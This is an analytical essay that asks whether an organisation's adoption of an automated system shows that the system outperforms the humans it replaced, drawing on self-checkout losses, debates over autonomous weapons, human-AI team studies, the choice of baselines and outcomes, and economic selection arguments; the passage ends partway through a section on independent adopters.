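# Does deployment show that an automated system outperforms the humans it replaces?

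## The claim that only better systems get adopted

People often reason that an automated system would not be in use unless it did the job at least as well as the people it replaced. The adoption inference is the step from "this system is in use" to "this system performs better than the people it replaced". It is appealing because organisations pay for these systems and suffer when they fail, so they have a reason to check them first. Also, an outsider who knows nothing else about a system usually knows that somebody chose it.

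An automated system is a machine or program that performs a task or makes a decision that a person used to, with or without human supervision. Adoption, or deployment, means putting a system into routine use, not just testing it. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people doing the same task under the same conditions without the system.

Self-checkouts are common in large supermarkets, although they seem to do worse than cashiers on one outcome, the loss of stock. The machine adds up the bill and takes the payment while the customer does the scanning, so the shop needs fewer cashiers. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, analysed data from 39 retailers for an industry report, which Retail Customer Experience summarised in *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026). In stores that have the machines, 54% of transactions now go through them.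 Hopkins estimated that a store's stock losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after it installed them, and stores with self-checkout lost 33% more than comparable stores without it. The most common cause was unscanned items, which occurred in an estimated 1% to 4.8% of transactions. The Grocer quotes Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss, the group that commissioned the report, as saying that most of the loss comes from ordinary customers making mistakes.

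Comparable stores are only a rough human baseline, because retailers may have put the machines into shops that differ in other ways. The effect also varied a good deal between retailers, but the before-and-after figure points in the same direction. Retailers have kept the machines anyway. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, a study of service work, reports that manufacturers and shops promoted them as quicker for customers and as a way to reduce staff costs. The chief executive of Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, said in a remark reprinted by Retail TouchPoints that the savings on labour exceeded the potential downsides. So the machines may save money without being more accurate than cashiers, and the shopper cannot judge their accuracy from the fact that stores use them.

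### Bogosian's argument about weapons

The clearest written version of the inference is in Kyle Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In August 2017, Elon Musk and more than a hundred experts asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which replace soldiers on the battlefield. Bogosian argued that nobody should put effort into such a ban. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the Army Research Office but said he had formed his opinions before then.

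Bogosian saw no reason to expect that autonomous weapons would make a tense standoff between two countries more likely to end in war, which was one of the worries he answered. If militaries decide that machines are competent enough to replace people in battlefield decisions, he wrote, "they will probably be at least as good at avoiding errors". He inferred how well the machines would avoid errors from the militaries' judgement that they are competent overall. He also claimed only that the machines would at least match people, which is slightly weaker than claiming they would be better.

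Elsewhere in the discussion, Bogosian again assumed that machines had replaced humans and inferred the machines' abilities from that. He argued that a machine that reasons as well as the soldiers it replaced would not fall to a simple hack, and that a machine able to run a whole theatre of war better than a human commander could tell a border scare from a real attack.

A commenter under the post disagreed strongly, writing that algorithms tend to work well until one of the programmers' assumptions fails or the system meets data unlike its training data. Automated weapons would probably make far fewer minor errors than soldiers but could still raise the chance of a major one, even if that chance stayed small. This is a problem for inferring superiority from adoption, because a buyer who runs trials will see the drop in minor errors but will probably never see the rare catastrophe.

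The commenter's example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Schapiro (2010), *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, gives the official figures, which the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission presented to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later. The Dow Jones index was already down about 3.9% at 2:42 pm. It fell a further 5.49% in the next five minutes, to 9.16% below the previous day's close, then rose 543 points in about 90 seconds. One stock that had opened above $40 traded for a penny.

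By 1 October 2010, regulators had published an explanation of the algorithms' actions, although the commenter thought that nobody really understood them. *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (Rooney, 2010) summarised the explanation. A large investor was using a program to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index when worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. As trading volume rose, the program placed more sell orders, and buyers ran short, first for the futures and then for individual shares. Selling more into heavy volume is sensible as long as heavy volume means plenty of willing buyers, but that afternoon it did not. Schapiro described evidence that some firms that had been trading actively pulled out once prices dropped.

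The episode therefore fits the commenter's description well, because an assumption that held on ordinary days failed on an unusual one. But it doesn't settle how automated trading compares with human trading, since human traders can panic on such days.

Bogosian made roughly this claim in reply to a commenter. He noted that soldiers also train for conditions that differ from the real ones, and that they break the laws of war and fire on their own side. He then argued that the weapons under discussion are the ones good enough to replace people, and that if machines made serious errors much more often than people do, "it's unlikely that the military will want to use them". The commenter was not persuaded, replying that people have common sense and can think in a new situation, and that competition had already pushed finance into handing decisions to machines and might do the same to armies.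 Bogosian thought armies changed too slowly for that. By his figures, tank crews had shrunk from six to four in seventy years, and destroyer crews from 350 to 250.

Bogosian and the commenter were partly discussing different kinds of error. Bogosian's filter removes weapons that make serious errors *much more often* than soldiers. The commenter was worried about an error too rare for any military to measure its frequency, and imagined an accidental war between the United States and China that killed 100 million people. The commenter wanted a person to approve every decision to kill. Bogosian doubted that anyone could draw such a line, since a human commander already gives general orders to fire and does not approve each shot.

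### Friends, enemies and civilians

Bogosian returned to the subject at greater length in *On AI weapons* (2019), posted under the forum username kbog. He argued that one should start from the fact that a military will adopt AI for a task only when the AI is competent enough at it, rather than from guesses about how good present AI systems are. No army, he reasoned, will field a weapon that cannot tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, because it would mistakenly attack its own side (fratricide). A machine that can tell two uniforms apart as well as a person can should also be able to tell an enemy uniform from civilian clothes. He concluded that no army will field a weapon that cannot distinguish enemies from civilians.

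An army has a direct, selfish reason to avoid shooting its own soldiers and a weaker one to avoid shooting strangers. Bogosian's argument depends mostly on the claim that a system able to do the first can also do the second, so a buyer who insists on the first ability gets both, whether or not the buyer wants the second. This claim is most plausible where everyone wears what they are supposed to wear. It's less clear for a fighter in ordinary clothes or a soldier trying to surrender, where the machine has to judge something other than a uniform.

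He also wrote that Western armies already count protecting civilians among their aims and generally adopt their own rules on the use of force for military reasons, without politicians having to impose them. Less professional armies care less about civilians, but their soldiers are also the most likely to commit abuses, so a controllable machine would have more room to improve on their conduct.

Bogosian also considered an objection to his own argument. An army might buy a machine that is better than soldiers at winning battles but worse at sparing bystanders, perhaps because it lacks common sense. He answered that winning also takes common sense, so a machine without it would be kept out of service, and that a machine's accuracy and memory might make it good at avoiding accidents well before it was useful in battle. He offered this as a possibility, without measurements; the closest he came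 to data was a rough calculation about the Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships. He concluded, more cautiously than his argument suggests, that it was unclear whether automation would raise or lower accidental deaths, except in the very long run, when he expected machines to do better.

By then he had also partly conceded the argument about the flash crash. He now wrote that fast, brittle machines could speed up the escalation of a violent incident, much as trading programs had done on Wall Street, and that escalation would probably become a worse problem overall. He thought other effects would soften it, for instance because a country can accept money for a destroyed robot but not for a dead soldier.

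### A general version

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has made a similar argument about unsafe technology in general. People would not fly if the risk of death outweighed the value of the trip, so if they do fly, they are better off on average, although some of them die. Either way, aeroplanes do not make the world worse. The more unsafe a technology is, the less reason anyone has to develop or use it. Garfinkel doesn't compare technology with a human baseline here, and his argument concerns harm to the world rather than skill at a job. But like Bogosian's, it rests on the idea that users screen out what is bad for them.

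Garfinkel described when this mechanism fails. The harm has to fall mainly on people other than the users, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory, but not when a bridge collapses under the people crossing it. He wrote that each unit of the technology has to bring its users large enough benefits at small enough risk to themselves and put large enough risks on others, and that its safety has to improve slowly enough for the problem to last. He thought weapons of mass destruction came close to meeting all of these conditions and that most technologies did not.

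A reader replied that competition can outweigh the incentive to be safe. The reader's example was the Cold War, when the United States kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air and its policymakers knowingly accepted a risk of accidents for the sake of military readiness. Several of the bombers crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though none of the crashes caused a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want a safer arrangement but could not provide one. The reader granted that the incentive to be safe was real, since the Americans eventually turned to missiles and submarines, but the change was slow, and in the meantime the Danes bore a risk they had not chosen.

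The same pressure could affect the choice between people and machines. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how America should respond if its rivals hand decisions to machines and the decisions are bad but faster. His question appears in the introduction to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI. A military that copied such a rival would knowingly adopt machines with worse judgement than its officers. Work's question was hypothetical, so it is not evidence that any military has done this, but Bogosian's argument does not account for such a buyer.

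### Four premises and two readings

Put together, these arguments depend on four claims about the people who adopt a system.

1. **Adopters choose for the outcome in question.** If the claim is that a weapon spares civilians, the army that bought it must have given real weight to sparing civilians. Garfinkel's conditions and Work's question both bear on this premise.

2. **Adopters can tell which option does better on that outcome.** They need a fair measurement of the system and of the people it would replace. The commenter's rare catastrophe is a problem here, because a trial of ordinary length will miss it.

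3. **The system they tested is the system they use.** The software, the surroundings and the people working with it have to be near enough to those in the trial. The commenter's point about failed assumptions belongs here, as do the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

4. **Adopters withdraw systems that turn out worse.** Something like this happened in 2025 at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced 45 job cuts on the ground that an AI phone bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and later reversed them. The bank had help in noticing. As ITPro reported, the staff union gathered information from its members, disputed the claim that calls were falling and complained to the labour regulator.

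If adopters want the right outcome, measure it properly and base their decision on the results, the system is better from its first day and does not need to be withdrawn. Withdrawal corrects mistakes in the measuring or testing. It does not help when an adopter gives the outcome little weight, because that adopter has little reason to act on bad results. For example, a supermarket chain can know exactly how much stock it loses and still keep its self-checkouts.

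The adoption inference can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, a system's routine use proves that it outperforms the people it replaced. One adopted system that does worse than they did would refute this. On the weak reading, adoption is some evidence of superiority, because organisations adopt better systems more often than worse ones. This reading is compatible with many such failures, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is.

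Bogosian's wording mostly fits the weak reading. He wrote "probably" in 2017, and in the comments he called the adoption of an error-prone weapon unlikely, not impossible. His 2019 argument about uniforms is closer to the strong reading. There he says without qualification that militaries will adopt only competent systems, and he proposes starting from that assumption instead of judging how good the systems are.

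How someone reads the claim affects who has to produce the measurements. In the comments under *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a defender of such weapons told an author that it was up to critics to show that designers would make the weapons less ethical than the alternatives. The author answered that anyone who creates a new system for killing people has a legal duty to show that it complies with international law.

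## What it means to beat a human baseline

The claim that a system is "better than humans" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the system works alone or with a person, which people it is compared with, which outcome counts, and under what conditions both sides do the task. The same system can outperform humans under some of these choices and do worse under others.

### Alone or together

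Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, while a program gets 90 right. An equally good doctor then reads the same scans with the program's answers on the screen. This doctor wrongly overrules the program seven times and correctly overrules it three times, so the pair gets 86 right. These results support both the manufacturer's claim that doctors do better with the program and a hospital manager's claim that the program does better without the doctor.

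Experiments with generative AI show the same pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 *below* whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In the same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, people with AI also scored above people alone (by 0.64) and below the better of the two (by 0.23).

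The second comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because choosing the better solo performer after seeing the results partly selects for good luck. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the few that tested the AI alone may be unusual. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses covered almost entirely different studies and found effects in the same direction.

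Whether a human-AI pair outperforms its better member depends largely on which one is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, pairs beat the better member by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. In the newer data, too, people gained more from working with an AI that was stronger than they were. Pairs did better when they divided the work than when both did all of it, although Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory and say it doesn't establish a cause.

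Adding a person may not help if the person and the AI make the same mistakes. If a doctor misses the same tumours as the program, for example, combining their answers will not recover them. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once the errors of the person and the AI are correlated beyond a critical level, no method of combining their answers beats the better one alone. On two sets of images that people had labelled, the team accuracy predicted by the paper's formulas had correlations of 0.94 and 0.91 with the observed accuracy.

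So a hospital's decision to give its doctors a program is at most evidence that doctors do better with the program than without it. On its own, the program might be much better or much worse than the doctors. Bogosian's commenter wants a person to approve every decision to kill, but the results suggest that if the machine were the better judge of targets, a person with a veto might make the decisions less accurate. However, the experiments tested generative AI, not weapons, and people want human approval for reasons other than accuracy.

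### Which people, under which conditions

A crash rate for all drivers includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and teenagers in their first month on the road. A driverless car could beat that rate and still crash more often than a sober, rested adult, so a driverless taxi company such as Waymo has to choose its human benchmark carefully. The right benchmark depends on the purpose. A city that wants fewer crashes should compare the cars with the actual mix of drivers whose trips they would replace. A careful driver who is thinking of switching to a driverless car should compare it with careful drivers.

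*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close AI comes to human abilities in general, recommends comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. It recommends giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. That baseline is sensible for measuring general ability but useless for judging a program that reads scans, because a hospital without the program would not give the scans to a random sample of adults. To judge whether a system's adoption shows that it outperforms humans, the baseline should be the people who did the job before, or who would be doing it now.

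The conditions under which people take the test matter just as much. Someone who studies a photograph for ten minutes will notice things they would miss in ten seconds, so a reader can't interpret the score without knowing how long people had. Researchers usually don't report these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks, or standard tests, from a software kit for evaluating AI models that work with images. An AI model located the relevant passages, and an author checked every entry. Only 49 of the reports gave any human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One of the 49 stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

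The audit covers one family of tests, and a company that buys a system may run a more careful trial. But when a model is reported to have passed the human level on one of these tests, readers often can't check even basic details, such as how long the humans were given.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked. Developers who call their baseline "expert" have to name the experts' fields. They also have to report any important difference between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and offer another point of reference.

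### Which outcome

The error rate is the most common measure of performance, but it can be misleading. Suppose an office's clerks decide 10,000 benefit claims a year and get 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A program gets only 1% wrong. Because the program costs almost nothing to run, the office also uses it to reopen old claims. It makes 50,000 decisions a year, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 500 even though the error rate has halved.

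The number of decisions is the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the exposure, so the rate can fall while the number of errors rises. That rise doesn't prove that the office made a mistake, because many of the reopened claims may have belonged to people whom the clerks had underpaid and the program helped. But we can't tell from the error rate alone whether that happened.

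Errors can also do more damage when they happen together. Suppose the program handles only the original 10,000 claims, and supervisors can correct up to ten wrong decisions a week. Over a 50-week year, the clerks make about four errors a week, and the supervisors catch nearly all of them. The program makes no errors for 49 weeks, then makes 100 in one week after a faulty update. The supervisors correct ten, and 90 people get the wrong decision. The program made half as many errors as the clerks but hurt far more people. Its errors came together because every copy of a program has the same fault, whereas clerks rarely all make the same mistake at once.

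A third outcome is the rare disaster, which was the commenter's worry about weapons. Compared with soldiers, a hypothetical weapon prevents 20 accidental deaths a year but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people. On average, that risk adds 100 deaths a year, so the weapon causes 80 more deaths a year than the soldiers would. Yet an army could use it for ten years with a 99% chance of seeing only the improvement. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

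### Good enough and better

An automated system beats a human baseline when it does better than the people doing the job on a stated outcome, by more than chance would explain. People who choose a system often ask instead whether it is good enough. A system can be good enough without beating the baseline, just as a learner can pass a driving test without driving better than the average motorist.

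Meeting a buyer's accuracy requirement shows that a system outperforms the staff only if the requirement is higher than the staff's own accuracy, measured on the same kind of cases. If the buyer requires 95% and the staff manage 90%, any system that truly meets the requirement is better than the staff. If the staff manage 97%, a system with 96% accuracy meets the requirement but is worse than they are. A system can also outperform people without being good enough for the job. If it gets 70% right where people get 60%, neither should do a job that needs 95%.

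Medical researchers often use a standard called non-inferiority, which allows a new method to do worse than the baseline, but only within a margin fixed in advance. If doctors find 90 of every 100 tumours and the margin is three, a program that finds 88 can pass, as long as the trial is large enough to rule out a true figure below 87. A hospital might reasonably adopt that program to save doctors' time, even though it finds fewer tumours than they do.

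Bogosian's argument about uniforms moves from machines with a "sufficient level of battlefield competence" to one that matches a human at telling friend from enemy. But an army might find a machine sufficient even if it mistook friends for enemies somewhat more often than soldiers do, because it was cheaper or kept soldiers out of danger. Elsewhere in the same post, Bogosian says the people an army could punish after an accident include procurement staff who failed to check that a weapon met its requirements, or who wrote bad requirements. He is describing an army that buys weapons to meet set requirements, which supports his conclusion only if those requirements are set at or above human-level performance.

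### The Phalanx gun

Bogosian's rough calculation about the Phalanx ship gun shows how much the choice of outcome matters. By his count, the gun has killed two people in accidents. To estimate how many more sailors might have died without it, he took four Phalanx-equipped American ships that had fatal incidents, the *Stark* (hit by a missile in 1987), the *Cole* (attacked by a suicide bomber in 2000), and the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain* (both in collisions with other ships in 2017). The incidents killed 71 of about 1,000 crew. He imagined replacing the ships' nine Phalanx guns with 18 less effective manual guns, which would need 36 more sailors. If those sailors had died at the same rate as the rest of the crew, about 2.5 would have died. He concluded that the Phalanx had more likely reduced deaths than increased them.

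It was fair for Bogosian to choose only ships that had disasters, because he was adding up deaths, not estimating the risk on a typical ship. On a ship where nobody died, extra gunners would have added no deaths to the total.

The two figures count different things. The two deaths resulted from mistakes involving the gun, while the 2.5 deaths are of sailors who happen to be aboard when a missile, a bomb or another ship hits theirs. The calculation leaves out how often gunners would kill someone by accident with a manual gun, so it can't show that the Phalanx makes fewer mistakes than they would, though including those accidents would help the Phalanx. The calculation is instead an argument about total deaths. A machine can save lives just by replacing people in a dangerous place, which is a good reason for a navy to buy one even if it is no better at shooting.

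Even as a comparison of totals, it is very fragile. If each Phalanx had replaced one manual gun instead of two, there would be 18 extra sailors and about 1.3 expected deaths, and the Phalanx would come out worse. The counts are also tiny. If accidental deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for the true average behind a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. The figure of 2.5 rests on only four incidents. This evidence can't distinguish two from 2.5, and Bogosian himself said only that it was more likely that the gun had saved lives.

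### Three jets over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. The first official account was *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the Middle East. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, that all six crew members had ejected safely and that the cause was under investigation.

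Many people took "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot missile was responsible, and connected the incident to the dispute over fully automated weapons. This was a natural guess, since Patriots had shot down allied aircraft near there in 2003. But the article also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report whose sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a fighter flown by a human pilot.

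The War Zone, a military news site, relayed the Journal's report and found it plausible given the damage to one of the jets, but could not confirm it. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the sources thought that a single F/A-18 might have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level bombing raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the Americans. Binnie (2026) reported their claim in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* and noted that the account of a single F/A-18 remained uncorroborated.

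The official explanation had still not appeared by the autumn. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote on 24 September that experts who studied images thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets, but that public information had not fully explained the mistaken identification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause. So the fighter pilot is the best-supported explanation so far, but not an established one.

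If that account is right, anyone who counted the incident against automated weapons in the first week should have counted it against human pilots instead. How to count it would still be unclear. Depending on which outcome is measured, the incident counts as no deaths, three lost aircraft or perhaps a single mistaken identification. Fighter pilots also rely on radar and on electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft, so the human baseline in air combat is already a person aided by machines, and either aid could have failed here.

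The incident suggests that the error rate is above zero, but we can't calculate the rate because nobody has published how many times Kuwaiti pilots met friendly aircraft and correctly held their fire. Another case may have followed on 4 December, when an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted the jet incorrectly. CENTCOM did not say whether a person or a system had made the error.

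### The idealised soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics often implicitly compare these weapons with a soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller argues that no such soldier exists. He points to decades of psychological research on biases, strong emotions and physical limits, all of which affect decisions most in dangerous and confusing situations such as combat. Soldiers can also feel compassion, but he argues that their stress and anger do more harm than their compassion does good.

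Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on the human baseline. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who held that a machine cannot do justice to the decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". But Heller's point is correct against critics who predict that machines will kill more civilians, because that prediction requires a comparison with how real soldiers behave.

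Heller goes further and says it is only a matter of time until autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. Soldiers' flaws make the human baseline easier to beat, but showing that machines beat it still requires measuring how they perform in the same confusing situations. People can also idealise the machine. Bogosian is right that autonomous weapons could be built without anger, egotism or fatigue, but a weapon without them can still fire at the wrong aircraft.

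## How strongly adoption counts as evidence

On the weak reading, adoption raises the probability that a system outperforms the people it replaced. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A system that is as likely to be better as not has even odds, or 1 to 1, and a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. With P standing for probability, the rule is:

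> odds after seeing adoption = odds before × P(adopted if better) / P(adopted if not better)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of adoption if the system outperforms the humans divided by the probability of adoption if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means adoption is no evidence either way.

Suppose that, in each case, an outsider starts with a 50% probability that a system outperforms the staff it would replace. A hospital that tests carefully adopts 80% of the systems that beat its staff and 20% of those that don't. The ratio of these rates is 4, so adoption raises the probability to 80%. An insurer that mainly wants to cut its wage bill also adopts 80% of the better systems, but it adopts 70% of the others because they save wages too. The ratio is only about 1.14, so adoption raises the probability to 53%. A town council has to favour low bids, and the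 less accurate systems are usually cheaper. It adopts 50% of the better systems and 60% of the rest, so adoption lowers the probability to 45%.

The hospital and the insurer adopt better systems at the same rate, but they reject the others at different rates, and outsiders rarely see those rejections. Adoption by a very selective buyer can therefore be strong evidence, even if that buyer adopts few systems. If it adopts 10% of the better systems and 1% of the rest, the ratio is 10, and adoption raises the probability that a system is better from 50% to 91%.

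"Not better" also covers everything from a system that matches the staff to a disastrous one. Bogosian thought a military was unlikely to want machines that made serious errors much more often than people. If he is right, an army might field 80% of the weapons that are better than soldiers, 80% of those that are equal or slightly worse, and none of those that are much worse. If half of the weapons that are no better than soldiers are much worse, the army fields 40% of the no-better group, so the ratio is 2 and the probability is 67%. A third of the weapons it fields are then no better than soldiers, even though it rejected all the much worse ones.

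The starting odds matter too. If one system in ten beats experienced staff at some difficult job, even the careful hospital's adoption raises the probability that its system is better from 10% to only 31%. The strong reading assumes that nobody adopts a system that isn't better, so the ratio is infinite and the starting odds don't matter.

### Competition without calculation

Anyone who defends the adoption inference needs a reason to think that real adopters resemble the hospital more than the insurer. The best reason comes from economics, and it doesn't assume that adopters choose carefully. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations.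 Before long, the only travellers still moving would be those on that road, and an observer might call them wise although they had only been lucky.

Milton Friedman made a stronger version of the argument in 1953. In a passage that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) quotes, he accepted that a firm's behaviour might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He argued that firms that happened to behave as if they were maximising their returns would still prosper, and the others would lose resources. Economists could therefore assume that firms maximise profit, even if no manager tries to.

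Neither economist was writing about automated systems, but the argument also applies to them. Suppose firms decide whether to automate by tossing a coin, so that adoption is no evidence at first. Each year, 5% of the firms with a better system fail, against 20% of the firms with a worse one. After ten years, about 60% of the first group and 11% of the second are still in business. Someone who finds a system in use at one of the survivors can multiply the odds that it is better by about 5.6, which raises a probability of 50% to 85%, even if no firm tested its system. After one year, the probability would rise only to 54%, so survival is weak evidence for a system that firms have only just bought.

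Friedman's version claims more than the adoption inference needs, which is only that firms find a way of doing the job better than their previous staff did, not the best possible way. Alchian expected successful firms only to be better than their competitors, and compared the market to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. But both versions are about profit, so competition can favour a less accurate system if it saves enough on wages, as may have happened with self-checkouts.

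### Winter's criticism

In his Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), the economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument using simple models of an industry in which firms followed different rules. He checked whether competition would produce the result Friedman expected. Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the answer depended on several key assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. He also pointed out in a dictionary entry, *Competition and Selection*, that economists can prove theorems in which only profit-maximising firms survive, but only with strong assumptions.

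Winter and Richard Nelson developed the criticism in a 1982 book, which Collins (2013) summarises in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. One of their points was that firms may never discover the best practice, and competition can't favour a practice that no firm has tried. If no surviving bank has a well-staffed call centre, a phone bot might beat every other bot on the market and still be worse than such a call centre would be.

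As successful firms grow, they can also change the conditions that made them successful. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) analysed this for firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own profits. Under reasonable conditions, competition drove out firms that failed to maximise profit. But as the surviving firms grew, they produced more, prices moved, and different firms became the most profitable. The market could cycle without ever settling at an efficient outcome. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) adds that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

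Survival can also depend more on caution than on good choices. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends over time, giving less weight to later ones. They proved that such a firm is certain to fail eventually, because it pays out so much that some run of bad luck will use up its reserves. A rival with a worse business but more cash might survive longer.

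Luck and protection weaken selection further. *Evolutionary Logics* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on its skill and on luck that persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results come to reflect luck more than skill, and competition can favour less skilled firms. The survey also describes a model by Barnett in which institutional advantages protect large organisations from failure even when they compete badly. The model predicts that large survivors will be weaker competitors, and Barnett found that they were.

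Something similar may have happened in Japan during the banking crisis of 1996–97. Relatively efficient firms closed while relatively inefficient ones survived, according to research by Nishimura and colleagues relayed in Klein's post *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007). The post also gives a rival explanation, in which odd lending practices by the banks favoured both the most and the least efficient firms over those in between, but on that account too, some of the weakest firms outlived better ones.

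These criticisms are a bigger problem for Friedman's conclusion than for the weak reading, which requires only that worse systems tend to disappear. But they show that this tendency can be very slight, and that sometimes better systems tend to disappear instead.

### When adoption is informative

Adoption is informative when something keeps the failure rate of firms with worse systems well above that of firms with better ones. The coin-toss example assumed rates of 20% and 5% a year. If firms with worse systems failed at a rate of 6% instead, ten years of competition would raise the probability only from 50% to about 53%.

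Adoption is strong evidence only if the adopter bears the losses from the program's mistakes. If those mistakes harm patients, defendants or passers-by who can't make the owner pay, a worse program costs its owner nothing extra, and the two groups of firms fail at the same rate. Payment rules therefore matter a great deal for products like mammography software. The losses also have to be large compared with the rest of the business. In biology, a harmful trait can "hitchhike" alongside a useful one, and *Evolutionary Logics* applies this idea to organisations. For example, a bank with a profitable mortgage business can keep using a bad phone bot for years.

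An owner's survival is strong evidence for a system only if worse systems fail often. Suppose the worse system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining its owner each year, and the better one never does. About 99% of the worse system's owners would still survive ten years, so surviving that long multiplies the odds that an owner has the better system by only 1.01. Competition is therefore a poor safeguard against the rare catastrophe that worried Bogosian's commenter.

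Adoption is also stronger evidence when failures are visible. Competition can remove a bad system without anyone seeing what went wrong, because a firm can go bankrupt from losses it never traced to its software. But firms fail slowly and for many reasons, and managers can drop a bad system much sooner if they notice it. Alchian was doubtful about this kind of trial and error. He wrote that it works only if managers can classify a trial as a success or a failure and compare the result with what other choices would have produced. They can't make that comparison when conditions keep changing.

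Finally, rivals must be able to choose differently. If a regulation or a dominant supplier pushes every firm towards the same system, its errors affect them all, so none falls behind the others. Many government departments have no rivals.

A company that trades shares with its own money comes close to meeting all these conditions. A bad program loses the company's money, often within days, and the losses appear in its accounts. Other companies also trade by other methods. If a program has lasted for years, that is decent evidence that it makes money on ordinary days, but not that it is safe in a crash like the one on 6 May 2010.

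Adoption by armies is weaker evidence than adoption by businesses. Armies can differ in what they adopt, but most fight too rarely to measure how often a weapon hits their own soldiers, and they don't go bankrupt. So competition gives only some support to Bogosian's claim about fratricide, and less to his conclusion about civilians, because civilian deaths harm an army less than the deaths of its own soldiers.

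### Ten adopters and two tests

Any single adopter may have been careless or unlucky, so a system that many organisations use seems safer to trust. How much safer depends on whether each organisation decided independently.

Suppose ten hospitals each privately test whether a program outperforms the staff it would replace, and each test is right 60% of the time. A hospital adopts the program if its own test result is positive. Each adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Ten independent adoptions multiply the odds that the program is better by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%.

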